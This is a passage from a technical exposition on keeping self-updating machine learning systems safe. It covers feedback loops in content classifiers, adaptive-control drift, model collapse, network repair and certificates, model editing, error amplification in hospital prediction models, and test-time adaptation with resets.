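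If the batch contains only violations, reweighting cannot help, because there are no acceptable cases to weight. In the two-feature classifier, every training step on a violation adds η(1 − p), which is always positive, to b. One step on the misspelled threat raised the score of a post with neither feature from 0.12 to 0.23. Further steps would push the score of every post towards 1.

Skewed scores can sometimes lead to better decisions. A classifier trained on the 50% batch holds back posts with a real risk above 1%. At the earlier costs of $200 for a missed threat and $1 for a wrongly held post, the service should hold back anything with a risk above 1 in 201, or about 0.5%. The skewed classifier is closer to that cutoff than a calibrated one with a threshold of 0.5. But the operator could also reach the right cutoff by keeping the scores calibrated and lowering the threshold to 0.005.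 The skewed scores are also useless for estimating how often the network breaks the condition, and the decision to halt the network depends on that estimate.

### Instability in adaptive control

Control engineers faced the problems of self-updating systems decades before anyone deployed a large neural network. An *adaptive controller* steers a machine and adjusts its own parameters as it runs to reduce the difference between what the machine does and what it should do. One X-15 rocket plane flew with such a controller until its fatal accident in 1967.

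The first problem is *parameter drift*. Suppose the controller's main parameter is its gain, k, which sets how strongly it corrects an error. Each second, k rises by the square of the measured error. In a perfect system, the error falls to zero and k stops rising. If sensor noise keeps the measured error at about 0.1, k rises by 0.01 a second, or 36 in an hour, although nothing is wrong with the machine. The controller can perform well throughout, so a monitor that checks only the error would not detect the drift.

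A high gain becomes dangerous when the machine has *unmodelled dynamics*, meaning behaviour that the designers left out of their equations, such as a delay or a vibration. Suppose they assume that each correction takes effect at once:

next error = current error − k × current error

With k = 1.5, an error of 1 becomes −0.5, then 0.25, and dies away. If the correction in fact responds to the error one step earlier, the equation is

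next error = current error − k × previous error

Starting from two errors of 1, the next values are −0.5, −2, −1.25, 1.75 and 3.63, and the swings keep growing. The designers' equation is stable for gains between 0 and 2, but the real machine is stable only between 0 and 1. A controller whose gain drifts upwards will pass 1 without warning.

In *Robustness of Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues at MIT (1982) used analysis and simulation to study how a wide class of adaptive controllers behaves when the model leaves out some of the system's dynamics. Their longer 1983 report, *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, found that two parts of the adaptive loop had infinite gain, which means that a small input can produce an unlimited response. As a result, a command that oscillated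 at certain frequencies, or a persistent disturbance in the measured output, could drive the controller's gain up until it excited the dynamics missing from the model.

Earlier proofs of stability had assumed that the model's equations had the right form and that there were no disturbances. The result from Rohrs and colleagues was controversial among control engineers. When a journal published their paper in 1985, the editor wrote that the paper had prompted discussion for years and added a commentary by the control theorist Karl Åström. Later researchers mostly tried to make the algorithms robust, and three remedies became standard.

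A *dead zone* stops the parameters from changing while the error is small. The version in *Contraction Metrics in Adaptive Nonlinear Control* (2019) sets the update to zero when the error is at or below a chosen threshold. In the drift example, a threshold of 0.15 would keep k constant when the measured error is 0.1. Designers have to know roughly how large the disturbances are, and the controller no longer learns from errors below the threshold. For a content classifier, the equivalent is to ignore small changes in accuracy that could be noise. Doing so would overlook rare violations, as the cost-based retraining schedules do.

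The second remedy is to *bound the parameters*. A method called projection lets them change normally but blocks any update that would take them past a fixed limit. *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (2013) shows that projection keeps a simple system's signals from growing without limit for a certain class of unmodelled dynamics, and tests this on the example Rohrs and colleagues had used to show instability. Choosing the limit is difficult. *Adaptive Pressure Control for Use in Variable-Thrust Rocket Development* (2017) reports that projection prevented drift in experiments, but that there was no well-defined procedure for setting the upper bound.

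An operator could prevent unlimited drift by limiting how far a neural network's weights may move from a trusted checkpoint, but this doesn't ensure that the outputs meet the condition. In the two-feature classifier, a single step of limited size pushed a harmless post over the threshold.

*Slow adaptation* makes each update small compared with the speed at which the machine responds, so that brief disturbances average out and the monitor has time to detect a change. It corrects overshooting but only delays growth that feeds on itself. In the threat-count example, suppose the service moves its estimate only a tenth of the way towards each new count. With s = 1.2, the distance from the stable point grows by 2% a round instead of 20%, so the estimate still keeps moving away, although the delay may give a person time to halt the system. If extra reviewers instead deterred threats, s would be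 negative. At s = −1.2, full updates overshoot by more each round, while the smaller updates shrink the distance by 22% a round and the estimate settles.

The textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) adds normalisation, which scales each update down when the signals are large, so that one extreme input cannot move the parameters far. The proofs behind all these methods apply to machines for which engineers know most of the equations. No comparable equations describe how millions of users respond to a classifier, so these methods are sensible precautions for neural networks, but the proofs do not guarantee stability there.

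### Training a model on its own outputs

A generative model, which produces text or images, can affect its own training data more directly. If people publish its outputs and the developer trains new models on them, each new model partly copies the last one. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, call the resulting decline *model collapse*. Early on, the model loses rare cases, and later its outputs become nearly uniform and bear little resemblance to the original data.

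Repeated self-updating can be unstable mainly because every dataset is finite. Suppose a phrase appears in 1 of every 10,000 posts, and the developer generates 10,000 posts to train the next model. The chance that none contains the phrase is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If the model only reproduces the frequencies in its training data, a phrase that disappears once can never return. Over enough generations, only one outcome survives. Researchers have also measured this collapse in networks that keep updating themselves. Limits on what the network can represent and flaws in the training procedure can add further errors. Since violations are usually rare, examples of them may be among the first to disappear, even though operators need those examples most.

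Shumailov and colleagues proved a similar result for a bell curve fitted again and again to its own samples. Its spread shrinks to zero, while its expected distance from the original data grows without limit. They also tested a language model with 125 million weights on Wikipedia text, training each generation on text that the previous one had written. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts real text better, was 34 after training on the original text. It rose by 20 to 28 points when later generations saw none of that text. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers led to a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original text, performance fell only slightly.

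In those experiments, new data replaced most or all of the old. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, asked what happens if the developer keeps everything. For linear regression, where each model is a straight-line formula fitted to the last one's noisy outputs, they compared the two cases exactly. If E is the error of the first model, trained on real data, then after n generations

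error with replacement = E × n

error with accumulation = E × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

With accumulation, generation i supplies only 1/i of the data, so its noise adds 1/i² to the squared error. The sum of these terms never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After 100 generations, replacement has multiplied the error by 100, while accumulation has multiplied it by less than 1.64.

The same pattern appeared in language models with 9 to 125 million weights trained on simple children's stories. Replacing the original stories with generated ones made the models worse in every case, while adding generated stories to the originals left them as good as before or slightly better. The larger dataset explains only part of the difference, because replacing the originals with a generated set as large as the accumulated one still made the models worse, though more slowly. In a model that generated images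 of faces, however, error kept rising slowly even with accumulation, and details such as glasses disappeared.

These results are compatible with those of Shumailov and colleagues, because the two groups made different assumptions about what happens to the old data. They also used different standards for collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues count it as avoided if the error stays below some limit, even if the model ends up worse than the first one. In their formula, accumulation can still leave the error 64% higher than the first model's. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) objects that accumulating so much synthetic data can produce a worse model than training on real data alone. Another reply, *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025), attributes collapse mainly to a progressive loss of information about the real data, and reviews a second remedy, adding new real data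 in every round.

New real data also matter because keeping all the old data slows corrections to the model. After ten batches of equal size, the newest makes up only a tenth of the dataset, so a new misspelling has little effect on training unless the operator gives it extra weight. Any wrong labels and other old mistakes also stay in the dataset.

Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, worked out how much new human data keeps such a loop stable. In their model the developer keeps all the old data and adds m examples with human labels and k examples with the current model's labels in each round. If a training run adds at most δ to a bias in its data, the total added bias never exceeds

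δ × (m + k)/m

With δ = 1 percentage point, the limit is 2 points if people label half the new examples, and 10 points if they label a tenth. If people label none, the formula gives no limit.

The size of δ depends on how the model chooses its labels. Taori and Hashimoto give the example of photographs of female health workers, two thirds nurses and one third doctors, with nothing to show which is which. A model that always picks the likelier label calls them all nurses and makes the next dataset more skewed, while one that picks labels at random in the original proportions leaves the balance unchanged. In their experiments with language models, toxic and repetitive text increased over the rounds, and random sampling was considerably more stable than beam search, which looks for the most probable text. Shumailov and colleagues generated their training text with beam search, which may have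 made their results worse.

A content classifier can't use this remedy directly, because holding back posts at random would enforce the rule unfairly. Its operators can instead keep its decisions out of the training labels, or store the probability rather than the decision. The limit also assumes that the inputs stay the same from round to round. People who misspell threats to get past a classifier break that assumption, and the loop then has the performative effects that Perdomo and colleagues studied.

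All these remedies work only if the developer can tell human data from model outputs. Taori and Hashimoto report that Google researchers began watermarking machine translations because they worried that their translation model would train on its own output. Shumailov and colleagues thought it unclear how anyone could track, at scale, the origin of text from many different models, and suggested that developers share information about what their models had produced.

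## Experiments that repair a network on the inputs that broke it

An operator can judge a retrained network by checking whether it now handles the triggering input correctly, whether it handles similar inputs that were not in the training data, and whether the update caused any *regressions*, cases that the network got right before and gets wrong now. In the two-feature classifier, the training step on the misspelled threat also fixed threats with new misspellings, but only because the classifier now holds back every post that names a group, which is a regression for the harmless ones.

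A *repair* changes a network's weights to fix particular failures, sometimes with a mathematical guarantee. Most repair experiments use small controllers for robots and medical devices, where engineers can express the rule as a distance or an angle and rerun the system thousands of times in simulation.

### A network that retrains while a safe controller drives

In the Neural Simplex Architecture, a safe baseline controller takes over while the failed network retrains. A program called the decision module rejects the network's proposed action and switches to the baseline if, one step later, the baseline might be unable to prevent a violation.

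The simulated rover in the experiments by Phan and colleagues has a top speed of 0.8 metres a second and brakes at 1.6 metres per second squared, so it needs 0.8²/(2 × 1.6) = 0.2 metres to stop from top speed. It must also stay 0.2 metres clear of obstacles, with another 0.01 metres allowed for gaps between its sensors. When the rover is at top speed, the module therefore switches to the baseline controller if the next action would bring the rover within 0.41 metres of an obstacle. The baseline controller brakes to a stop, turns to a safe heading chosen at random and drives on.

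The network regains control when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away. The extra 0.4 metres is the distance the rover covers in five steps at top speed, and it keeps control from constantly switching back and forth. Returning control too early would not cause a collision, because the module would still check the next action.

The training program updates the network once for every step that the baseline controller is in charge. An action that triggers a switch subtracts 20,000 points, and reaching the target adds 10,000. Phan and colleagues kept the million examples from the original training and let new ones gradually replace them, which made the updates more stable than starting with an empty pool. They also added random noise to the network's proposed actions to get more varied examples.

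The module switched controllers in 456 of 10,000 runs, which produced about 71,000 updates. Phan and colleagues then tested several versions of the network without the baseline controller, from the same 1,000 random starting points:

| Updates | Runs with an action that would trigger a switch | Runs that ran out of time | Runs that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 35 | 865 |
| 20,000 | 79 | 49 | 872 |
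| 50,000 | 43 | 50 | 907 |
| 71,000 | 8 | 22 | 970 |

The repair also worked from new starting points, although the 12 obstacles stayed in the same places. In randomly arranged fields the network did well but not perfectly. Eight failures in 1,000 runs are also too many to justify removing the decision module. After 20,000 updates the rover was safer, but it ran out of time more often and its average reward was lower than before retraining. These problems were gone by the last update, though the rover could still have become worse from some starting points without this being visible in the totals. Another three million samples of ordinary training helped much less than the 71,000 updates, which supports concentrating retraining on the situations where the network failed.

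An artificial pancreas, which delivers insulin to people with type 1 diabetes, has a weaker fallback. No controller can take back an excessive dose, so the baseline controller can only turn the pump off. This protects against low blood sugar, the condition in the experiment, but not against high blood sugar.

Phan and colleagues deliberately under-trained the network for a simulated pancreas. The decision module switched to the baseline controller in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the next 9,600. The network trains only while the baseline controller is in charge, so its weights did not change during those 9,600 runs. By the 3/n formula, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is therefore about 1 in 3,200. In a separate test on 1,000 starting states, the original network failed every time, while the retrained network never failed and earned 2.9 times the average reward. However,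 the simulated patient followed the same equations the decision module used, so the limit does not apply to a real patient whose body responds differently.

### Training a controller together with its certificate

The Neural Simplex Architecture requires a safe controller and a model of the system. In *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring*, Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger (2024) developed a method for engineers who have neither, and who can run and observe the system but don't know its equations.

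Their method trains two networks, a controller and a *barrier certificate*. The certificate gives every state of the system a score, B, and proves that the system is safe if three conditions hold:

- B is at least 0 in every starting state.
- B is below 0 in every unsafe state.
- Wherever B is at least 0, its rate of change plus B is at least 0.

The third condition limits how fast the score B can fall. If B starts at 1, it is at least e^(−t) after t seconds. This lower bound is about 0.05 after three seconds and never reaches zero, so the system can't enter an unsafe state. A trained certificate may break these conditions in some states, in which case it doesn't prove that the system is safe.

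The monitor checks for unsafe states and broken certificate conditions. A broken condition can trigger a warning before a collision, while the controller could still avoid it. Each flagged state becomes a training example, with a loss equal to the amount by which it breaks a condition. For instance, an unsafe state with a score of 0.4 adds 0.4 to the loss before averaging. Training adjusts the weights of both networks to reduce the loss.

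Yu and colleagues tested this on a simulated delivery drone flying among 1,024 others. The original controller kept the drone out of unsafe states 93.99% of the time. A simple monitor that flagged only unsafe states found 878 violations, and retraining on them raised the figure to 96.61%. A monitor that also checked the certificate found 548, and retraining on those instead raised it to 99.13%. The second monitor probably did better because it gave early warnings, whereas a drone in an unsafe state has already made the mistake that led there.

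These percentages come from 50 further flights, so they show that the fix worked in similar situations, but not whether the drone would now pass safely through each of the original flagged states. The repaired certificate still broke its third condition about 9% of the time, so it did not prove safety. Yu and colleagues say that a repaired controller could in principle perform worse than the original, although they never saw this happen. They recommend the method for controllers that are already safe at least 90% of the time.

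### Repairing only the area around a new obstacle

If engineers do know the equations, they can preserve a valid certificate and repair only the part affected by a change. Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, tested this with new obstacles. The certificate no longer covered every unsafe state, although nobody had observed the network committing a violation.

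The method draws a box around the obstacle and leaves the controller and certificate unchanged outside it. If the obstacle runs from 2 to 3 along one dimension, for example, the default box runs from 0 to 5. Inside the box, the method first keeps the controller and recalculates only the last layer of the certificate. If this fails, it adjusts the controller too, and if that also fails, it retrains both networks inside the box. It then checks that the scores inside and outside are compatible wherever the system can cross the boundary.

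A box contains infinitely many states, but the method needs to check only a grid of points. Suppose a condition requires a quantity to stay below zero, the quantity changes by at most 2 per unit of distance, and every state is within 0.05 of a grid point. If the quantity is at most −0.1 at every grid point, it can't rise above zero between them. For a fixed controller, each of these requirements is linear in the weights of the certificate's last layer, so linear programming can find suitable weights or show that none exist within the allowed range.

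Lv and colleagues tested local repair on four systems: two small control problems, a car climbing a hill, and a pendulum. They added five obstacles to each system, one at a time, and local repair succeeded in every case. They give detailed runtimes for the first three obstacles on each system. In those 12 cases, global retraining, which trains a new controller and certificate for the whole system, succeeded three times and failed to finish within two hours the other nine times.

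Both methods succeeded in only three cases, where local repair was 3.5 to 26 times faster than global retraining, with an average of 17.3. On the first control problem, local repair took 68 seconds and global retraining took 1,516. On the hill-climbing car, the first two stages of local repair failed, but the whole process still took 322 seconds, compared with 1,114 for global retraining. Repairs for later obstacles were usually faster because the method could start from an already repaired certificate, and the car's second obstacle took 29 seconds.

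Lv and colleagues also compared repair with a *shield*, a program that monitors the network and intervenes when an action would be unsafe, but never changes the weights. They ran each version 200 times. On the first control problem with three obstacles, the shield intervened 1,354 times and used 573 seconds of computing time, while repair used 96. The repaired controller succeeded in every run and the shield in 97%. On the second control problem, the repaired controller succeeded in every run and used 115 seconds, while the shield succeeded in 99% and used 159.

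A shield can still be the better choice for an obstacle that will soon disappear, and the paper recommends one in that case. With one obstacle on the first problem, the shield used about 1.35 seconds per run, so the 68-second repair saved time only after about 50 runs.

The main regression was in reward, which after five obstacles was 16.2% lower on average for the repaired controllers than for the originals. Some of this loss may be unavoidable because the robot has to go around the obstacles. Repair failed on both the car and the pendulum when the box was 40% smaller than the default. With a box 40% larger, both needed local retraining, which took about 7 and 14 minutes. The safety guarantee assumes that the system detects the obstacle accurately and behaves as its equations predict.

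### What provable repair guarantees

Provable repair uses similar mathematics to correct a network's outputs directly. Many networks are built from units called ReLUs, which output zero for a negative input and pass a positive input through unchanged. Suppose a network with two of them computes

y = 3 × max(0, x) + 1 × max(0, x − 2)

and the condition is that y must not exceed 10 for any x from 0 to 4. At x = 3.5 the output is 12, so this is a triggering input. Lowering the first weight from 3 to 2.43 brings that output down to 10, but the output at x = 4 is still 11.7. The repair fixed the triggering input and left a violation next to it.

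A repair can cover the whole range because the network's graph consists of straight lines that meet at x = 2. The largest value on a straight line is at one end, so checking x = 0, 2 and 4 is enough. Lowering the first weight to 2 gives outputs of 0, 4 and 10, which proves that no input in the range breaks the condition. At x = 5, which is outside the range, the output is 13.

This repair also lowers the output at x = 1 from 3 to 2, although nothing was wrong there. Lowering the second weight from 1 to −1 would also meet the condition and leave every output up to x = 2 unchanged. That change to the weights is larger but causes less damage, so minimising the weight change doesn't necessarily minimise regressions.

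In a larger network, a set of inputs that activate the same ReLUs is called a *linear region*. If only the last layer changes, the regions stay the same and linear programming can find the repair. Changing an earlier layer moves the boundaries between regions, which makes the problem much harder. Sotoudeh and Thakur's *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) avoids this by using two copies of the network. One copy keeps the original weights and determines which units are active, while the repair changes the values the other copy computes. The method can guarantee the condition for listed inputs or for every input in specified regions.

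Majd, Clark and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Robot Learning in Assistive Devices through Neural Network Repair*, object that changing what a unit computes without changing where it switches on can make the output jump. Suppose a unit switches on at x = 2 and computes x − 2, so its output starts at 0. If the repair changes the calculation to x − 3 but the unit still switches on at 2, its output drops from 0 to −1 at that point. That may be acceptable in a classifier but could be dangerous in a robot's leg.

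A later method, REASSURE, adds a patch that corrects the output throughout the linear region containing the faulty input. The guarantee covers every input in that region, but a slightly different input may fall in a neighboring region, where the guarantee does not apply. Majd and colleagues found that the patches made the network much less accurate inside the repaired regions.

### Repair, fine-tuning and retraining on the same failures

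Majd and colleagues compared four methods on a network that controls a powered prosthetic ankle. The network had three hidden layers of 32 units and had learned from one healthy person's walking data. They imposed three conditions separately: a limit on the ankle's angle, a limit on how fast the angle could change, and a ban on certain combinations of thigh and ankle angles.

The paper's own method changes one layer. It minimises the error on the original training task while requiring the network to meet the condition on every repair example. Each ReLU may be on or off for each example, so repairing a layer of 32 units on 150 examples can involve 4,800 yes-or-no choices. Fine-tuning and retraining instead needed people to write a correct output for each faulty example, and both continued until the network passed on all of them. These three methods therefore always fixed the inputs that had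 broken the network, but they differed in their results on 2,000 test examples.

Each cell below gives the share of violations fixed, the share of test examples that went from safe to faulty, and the time taken, averaged over 50 runs:

| Method | Angle limit | Speed limit | Banned combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer repair | 99%; 0.09%; 233 s | 98%; 0.19%; 112 s | 93%; 0.11%; 480 s |
| Fine-tuning | 97%; 0.95%; 25 s | 88%; 2.47%; 8 s | 72%; 0.27%; 18 s |
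| Retraining from scratch | 98%; 0.65%; 127 s | 98%; 0.28%; 101 s | 76%; 0.12%; 180 s |
| REASSURE | 97%; 0%; 14 s | 19%; 85%; 30 s | No solution |

Fine-tuning was fast but caused more regressions than layer repair or retraining. On the speed limit, it fixed 88% of violations but made 2.47% of the test examples faulty, so it would create more violations than it removed unless at least about 3% of the inputs were violations to begin with. Retraining from scratch did nearly as well as layer repair on the first two conditions, but fixed far fewer violations of the third. REASSURE caused no regressions on the angle limit but a great many on the speed limit.

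When violations are rare, a repair can introduce more faults than it fixes, even if its regression rate is very low. If 1 output in 10,000 is a violation, a repair that fixes 99% of violations and makes 0.09% of outputs faulty removes about one violation per 10,000 outputs and adds nine faulty outputs. The 0.09% is uncertain because it amounts to about two of the 2,000 test examples and varied widely between runs.

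Layer repair guarantees the condition only for the examples it receives. Majd and colleagues propose extending the guarantee by alternating repair with a verifier, a program that searches the allowed inputs for remaining violations and passes any it finds back to the repair program. This process may not end, but if it does, the network meets the condition for every allowed input. Repair is also slow for larger networks, taking up to ten hours for layers of up to 256 units. On the real prosthesis, the repaired networks kept within the angle and speed limits during ten-minute walks, but only one person took part.

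Some conditions concern what happens after the network acts, such as whether a robot hits a wall. For these, the follow-up by Majd, Clark and colleagues (2024), *Repairing Neural Networks for Safety in Robotic Systems using Predictive Models*, trains a second network to predict the consequences of an action. The repair then penalises actions predicted to cause a violation. This method can change several layers at once, but loses the mathematical guarantee that a solution exists or that the repair will find it.

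A robot in a simulated hospital had learned its routes from 60 joystick demonstrations. Repairing its network raised the share of trips that reached their goal from 68.7% to 98.1%, and the share of safe sensor readings from 74.4% to 97.8%. Robots trained by two reinforcement learning methods with the same three hours of simulation were about as safe or slightly safer, but reached the goal in only 72% to 78% of trips. They needed at least 15 more hours to approach the repaired robot's success rate. Repair depended on an accurate collision predictor. When its accuracy was below 96%, the repaired robot reached its goal in fewer than 90% of trips, though at least 94% of its readings stayed safe.

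The same method fixed at least 99% of unsafe test examples for a prosthetic leg. But in situations that were already safe, it increased the error in the network's predicted ankle angles by 2% when the network could use pressure sensors in the shoe and by 30% when it could not. Checking only whether the pressure stayed within its limit would not have revealed this increase.

### Editing one fact in a language model

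A large language model has billions of weights, far too many for the exact repair method used on a prosthesis controller. *Model editing* changes a small fraction of them to alter the model's answer to a question about one subject, such as who leads a particular country. ROME, published in 2022, treats one of the model's weight matrices, W, as a lookup table. The model represents the subject as a list of numbers called a key, k, and multiplies it by W to get a value, Wk, which influences the answer.

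To replace the old value with a new one, v, the simplest edit is

new W = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

Multiplying the new matrix by k gives exactly v, so the lookup for the edited subject is correct. A differently worded question gets the new answer if it produces nearly the same key. The edit also changes the value for every other key j, by the correction v − Wk multiplied by (k·j)/(k·k). If that ratio is 0.1 for an unrelated fact, its value changes by a tenth of the correction. ROME reduces this interference by accounting for which keys are common, but does not eliminate it.

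One such disturbance may not change any answers, but repeated edits add up. If every edit has the same size, points in a random direction and overlaps with an unrelated key by 0.1, the total disturbance grows with the square root of the number of edits. After 100 edits it is √100 × 0.1 = 1, as large as a deliberate edit. MEMIT, ROME's successor, spreads changes over several layers and can insert thousands of facts in one calculation that accounts for their interactions, but it can't do this for edits that arrive one after another. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) found that models edited repeatedly with either method gradually lost earlier edits and other abilities, then deteriorated abruptly.

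AlphaEdit, presented in 2025, estimates which keys represent knowledge to preserve and removes the part of each edit that would affect them. Suppose the protected key is (1, 0) and the edited subject's key is (0.6, 0.8). An ordinary edit would give the protected fact 60% of the correction. Removing the first component leaves (0, 0.8), which is then rescaled so that the edited subject gets its full correction and the protected fact gets none.

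But an unprotected third key, (0, 1), would now receive 125% of the correction instead of 80%. The method therefore depends on how well the protected sample covers what the model knows. In its developers' tests, models kept their general abilities through thousands of successive edits.

Testing methods can also make edits look more successful than they are. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) reports that earlier tests often gave the model the correct beginning of the answer as it produced the rest. Success rates were much lower when the model had to write the whole answer, and long sequences of edits still caused severe failures. Editing also works only if developers can locate the subject's key. Deception and cheating have no single key, so developers have mostly tried to correct them with further training.

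## Experiments with networks that keep updating themselves

In most repair experiments, people knew which outputs were wrong. A self-updating system often has to learn from labels that its own predictions have influenced, or from inputs without labels. Two simulations of hospital care show how a model's mistakes can enter the labels. Research on test-time adaptation, in which a network adjusts itself to unlabelled live inputs, shows how long a network can keep updating before the updates do more harm than good.

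### When a trusted error becomes the next label

In *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (2020), Adam, Chang and colleagues simulated a model that predicts which intensive care patients will die. If the model wrongly predicts a death and the doctors trust it, they may move the patient to palliative care, which relieves suffering but doesn't treat the illness. The patient then dies, so the prediction looks correct in the records used to train the next model. If the model wrongly predicts survival, the records stay accurate, because the patient is treated and still dies.

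The data covered 31,269 patients at a Boston hospital between 1996 and 2019, about 10% of whom died. Whenever the model wrongly predicted a death and a simulated doctor trusted the prediction, the program changed that patient's label from "survived" to "died" and used the new label for retraining. A model retrained every year did much better than one trained only on the first two years when the labels were accurate, but did worse when they were altered.

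AUC, a common measure of accuracy, did not reveal the problem. AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who died a higher score than a randomly chosen survivor. It depends only on the order of the scores, so it stays the same if every patient's score rises but the order doesn't change. In one test with 50 updates, AUC was stable while the *false positive rate*, the share of survivors the model predicted would die, kept rising.

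The simulation reset the model's threshold after every update to hold the false positive rate at a required level, such as 20%. This failed because some of the labels used to set the threshold were wrong. Suppose 900 of 1,000 new patients would survive with treatment, and the model wrongly predicts death for 180 of them. If the doctors follow every prediction, the records show 280 deaths and 720 survivors. A threshold that flags 20% of the recorded survivors adds 144 false positives, so the actual false positive rate is 324 out of 900, or 36%. Two more rounds with new patients raise it to 49% and then 59%. This example sets the threshold using only the newest patients, whereas the simulation also used the original training data, which slows the rise.

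Meanwhile, the model appears to improve. If it correctly predicted 70 of the 100 unavoidable deaths, the records now show 250 correct predictions out of 280, so its apparent success rate rises from 70% to 89%. Adam and colleagues proposed treating a sudden rise in this rate as a warning. When the model had 1,000 training examples and an initial false positive rate of 20%, their statistical test detected the loop after 20 new patients, before the false positive rate had risen. With 100 training examples, detection took 30 patients, and by then the false positive rate was 46%.

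In *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022) describe *error amplification*, in which a model gets worse because it trains on data that its own errors have corrupted. Hospitals often test a model in a *silent trial*, which hides its predictions about real patients from doctors. The paper points out that such a trial can't detect error amplification, because hidden predictions don't affect treatment.

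### What slows error amplification

In the 2020 simulation, the false positive rate rose more slowly when doctors accepted 50% of the model's wrong predictions than when they accepted all of them. The researchers also tried reducing the doctors' trust as the model's error rate rose. This helped one type of model but not a random forest, because the simulation measured the error rate on the original training data. The forest's threshold had risen during the updates, so it made fewer false positives on that data and the simulated doctors trusted it more. An operator who checks a self-updating system only against an old test set could make the same mistake.

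The 2022 study mostly assumed the worst case, in which every false positive changes a label. It also compared a model with a 20% false positive rate, where only half of the false positives changed a label, with a model with a 10% rate, where all of them did. The first model deteriorated considerably less, although both corrupted about the same number of labels at first. Random corrections also catch errors that the model makes with high confidence, while a stricter threshold removes only borderline ones. Human checks can therefore do more good than a stricter threshold that prevents the same number of wrong labels, provided that the checkers don't simply follow the model.

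Engineers often pick the threshold with the best F1 score, which balances missed cases against false positives. On the hospital data, that threshold gave a false positive rate of 19%. Adam and colleagues accepted a slightly lower F1 score to bring the rate down to 9%. After a few years of updates, the model that started at 9% was better, even on F1.

Larger networks were more vulnerable at high error rates. With an initial false positive rate of 20%, a network with four hidden layers deteriorated much faster than a simple model with none, because it had enough capacity to learn the wrong labels as well as the right ones. The larger network performed better when the labels were accurate and there was enough data. Standard methods that discourage a network from fitting every detail of its training data substantially reduced the damage from wrong labels.

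Keeping the old data also helped, as it did for generative models trained on their own outputs. In the 2020 simulation, the false positive rate rose fastest when each update was a single training step on the newest batch. Retraining on only the past year's data was also among the worst options, although earlier research on the same hospital had recommended it as the quickest way to adapt to a new records system. In the 2022 study, frequent updates did more damage than infrequent ones only when older data was discarded.

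The most effective remedy in both studies was a crude one that excluded from the new training data every patient whom the model expected to die. This removes all the corrupted labels, but also the deaths that the model predicted correctly. More sophisticated methods measured how much each example helped or harmed the model in order to identify the corrupted labels. On credit-risk data, none of these methods found labels corrupted by error amplification more reliably than chance.

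A cheaper option is to change the score used in training. If α is the known false positive rate, the program replaces the model's score for an example with

adjusted score = α + (1 − α) × score

With α = 0.2, a score of 0.51 becomes 0.61. If the label is "died", training then pushes the original score towards 1 about a third less strongly than it otherwise would. This slowed the deterioration on the hospital data but helped less on an income dataset.

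These simulations model a severe case, and neither includes the opposite effect, in which a correct warning looks like a false positive in the records because doctors acted on it and saved the patient. A model trained on those records may learn to stop giving the warning.

### Adapting to inputs without labels

*Test-time adaptation* changes a deployed network's weights using the inputs it is currently processing. The usual aim is to cope with a change in the data, such as fog in front of a camera, before anyone has collected and labelled new examples. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, introduced a method that became the basis for many others. It makes the network more confident in its own predictions, measuring their uncertainty by *entropy*:

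H = −Σ p ln p

where the sum runs over the probabilities p of all the possible answers. If a network gives "cat" a probability of 0.6 and "dog" 0.4, H is 0.67. If it gives them 0.9 and 0.1, H is 0.33. Tent changes the weights to lower H, so it would move the first prediction towards the second whether or not the picture shows a cat.

This can work because confident predictions tend to be correct more often. To limit the risk, Tent changes less than 1% of the network's parameters. These belong to layers that standardise the network's internal signals by subtracting the current batch's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, then multiply the result by a scale and add a shift. Tent trains only the scales and shifts. It updates them after predicting a batch, so the change affects the next batch.

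Wang and colleagues tested Tent on ImageNet-C, which contains photographs altered by blur, noise, simulated weather and other disturbances. The error rate with Tent was 44.0%, compared with 49.9% when the network updated only the means and standard deviations. Tent raised the error rate from 71.3% to 79.8% on a harder task, in which a network trained on handwritten digits had to read house numbers from street photographs.

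### Resets on long streams

Early tests restarted the network from its original weights for each type of disturbance, so they couldn't show what happens when updates continue. In *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) built streams of 7.5 million images in which one disturbance gradually replaced another. They counted a network as *collapsed* if it became less accurate than the same network without updates, which happened with all but one of the leading methods.

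Their own method, RDumb, returns the network to its original weights after every 1,000 updates, or 64,000 images. Between resets it uses ETA, a refinement of Tent that ignores very uncertain predictions and inputs similar to those already seen. EATA, the one leading method that did not collapse in the main test, adds a penalty for moving the weights away from their original values. The table gives the percentage of images classified correctly at three levels of difficulty:

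| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
| Means and standard deviations only | 42.6 | 27.9 | 6.8 |
| Tent | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| ETA | 41.4 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| EATA | 48.2 | 35.4 | 8.7 |
| RDumb | 49.3 | 38.9 | 9.6 |

EATA also collapsed on the medium stream when Press and colleagues used a different type of network, a vision transformer. RDumb did not.

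Resets work because the network adapts quickly and deteriorates slowly. In separate tests, ETA reached its best accuracy after about 200 updates, so resetting every 1,000 updates sacrificed little accuracy. Resetting every 125 updates lowered accuracy from 46.7% to 42.1%, while resetting every 2,000 lowered it only to 46.4%. A fixed schedule also requires no monitoring. Press and colleagues found that the scales and shifts kept growing during adaptation, but they became very large only after accuracy had collapsed, which was too late to serve as a warning.

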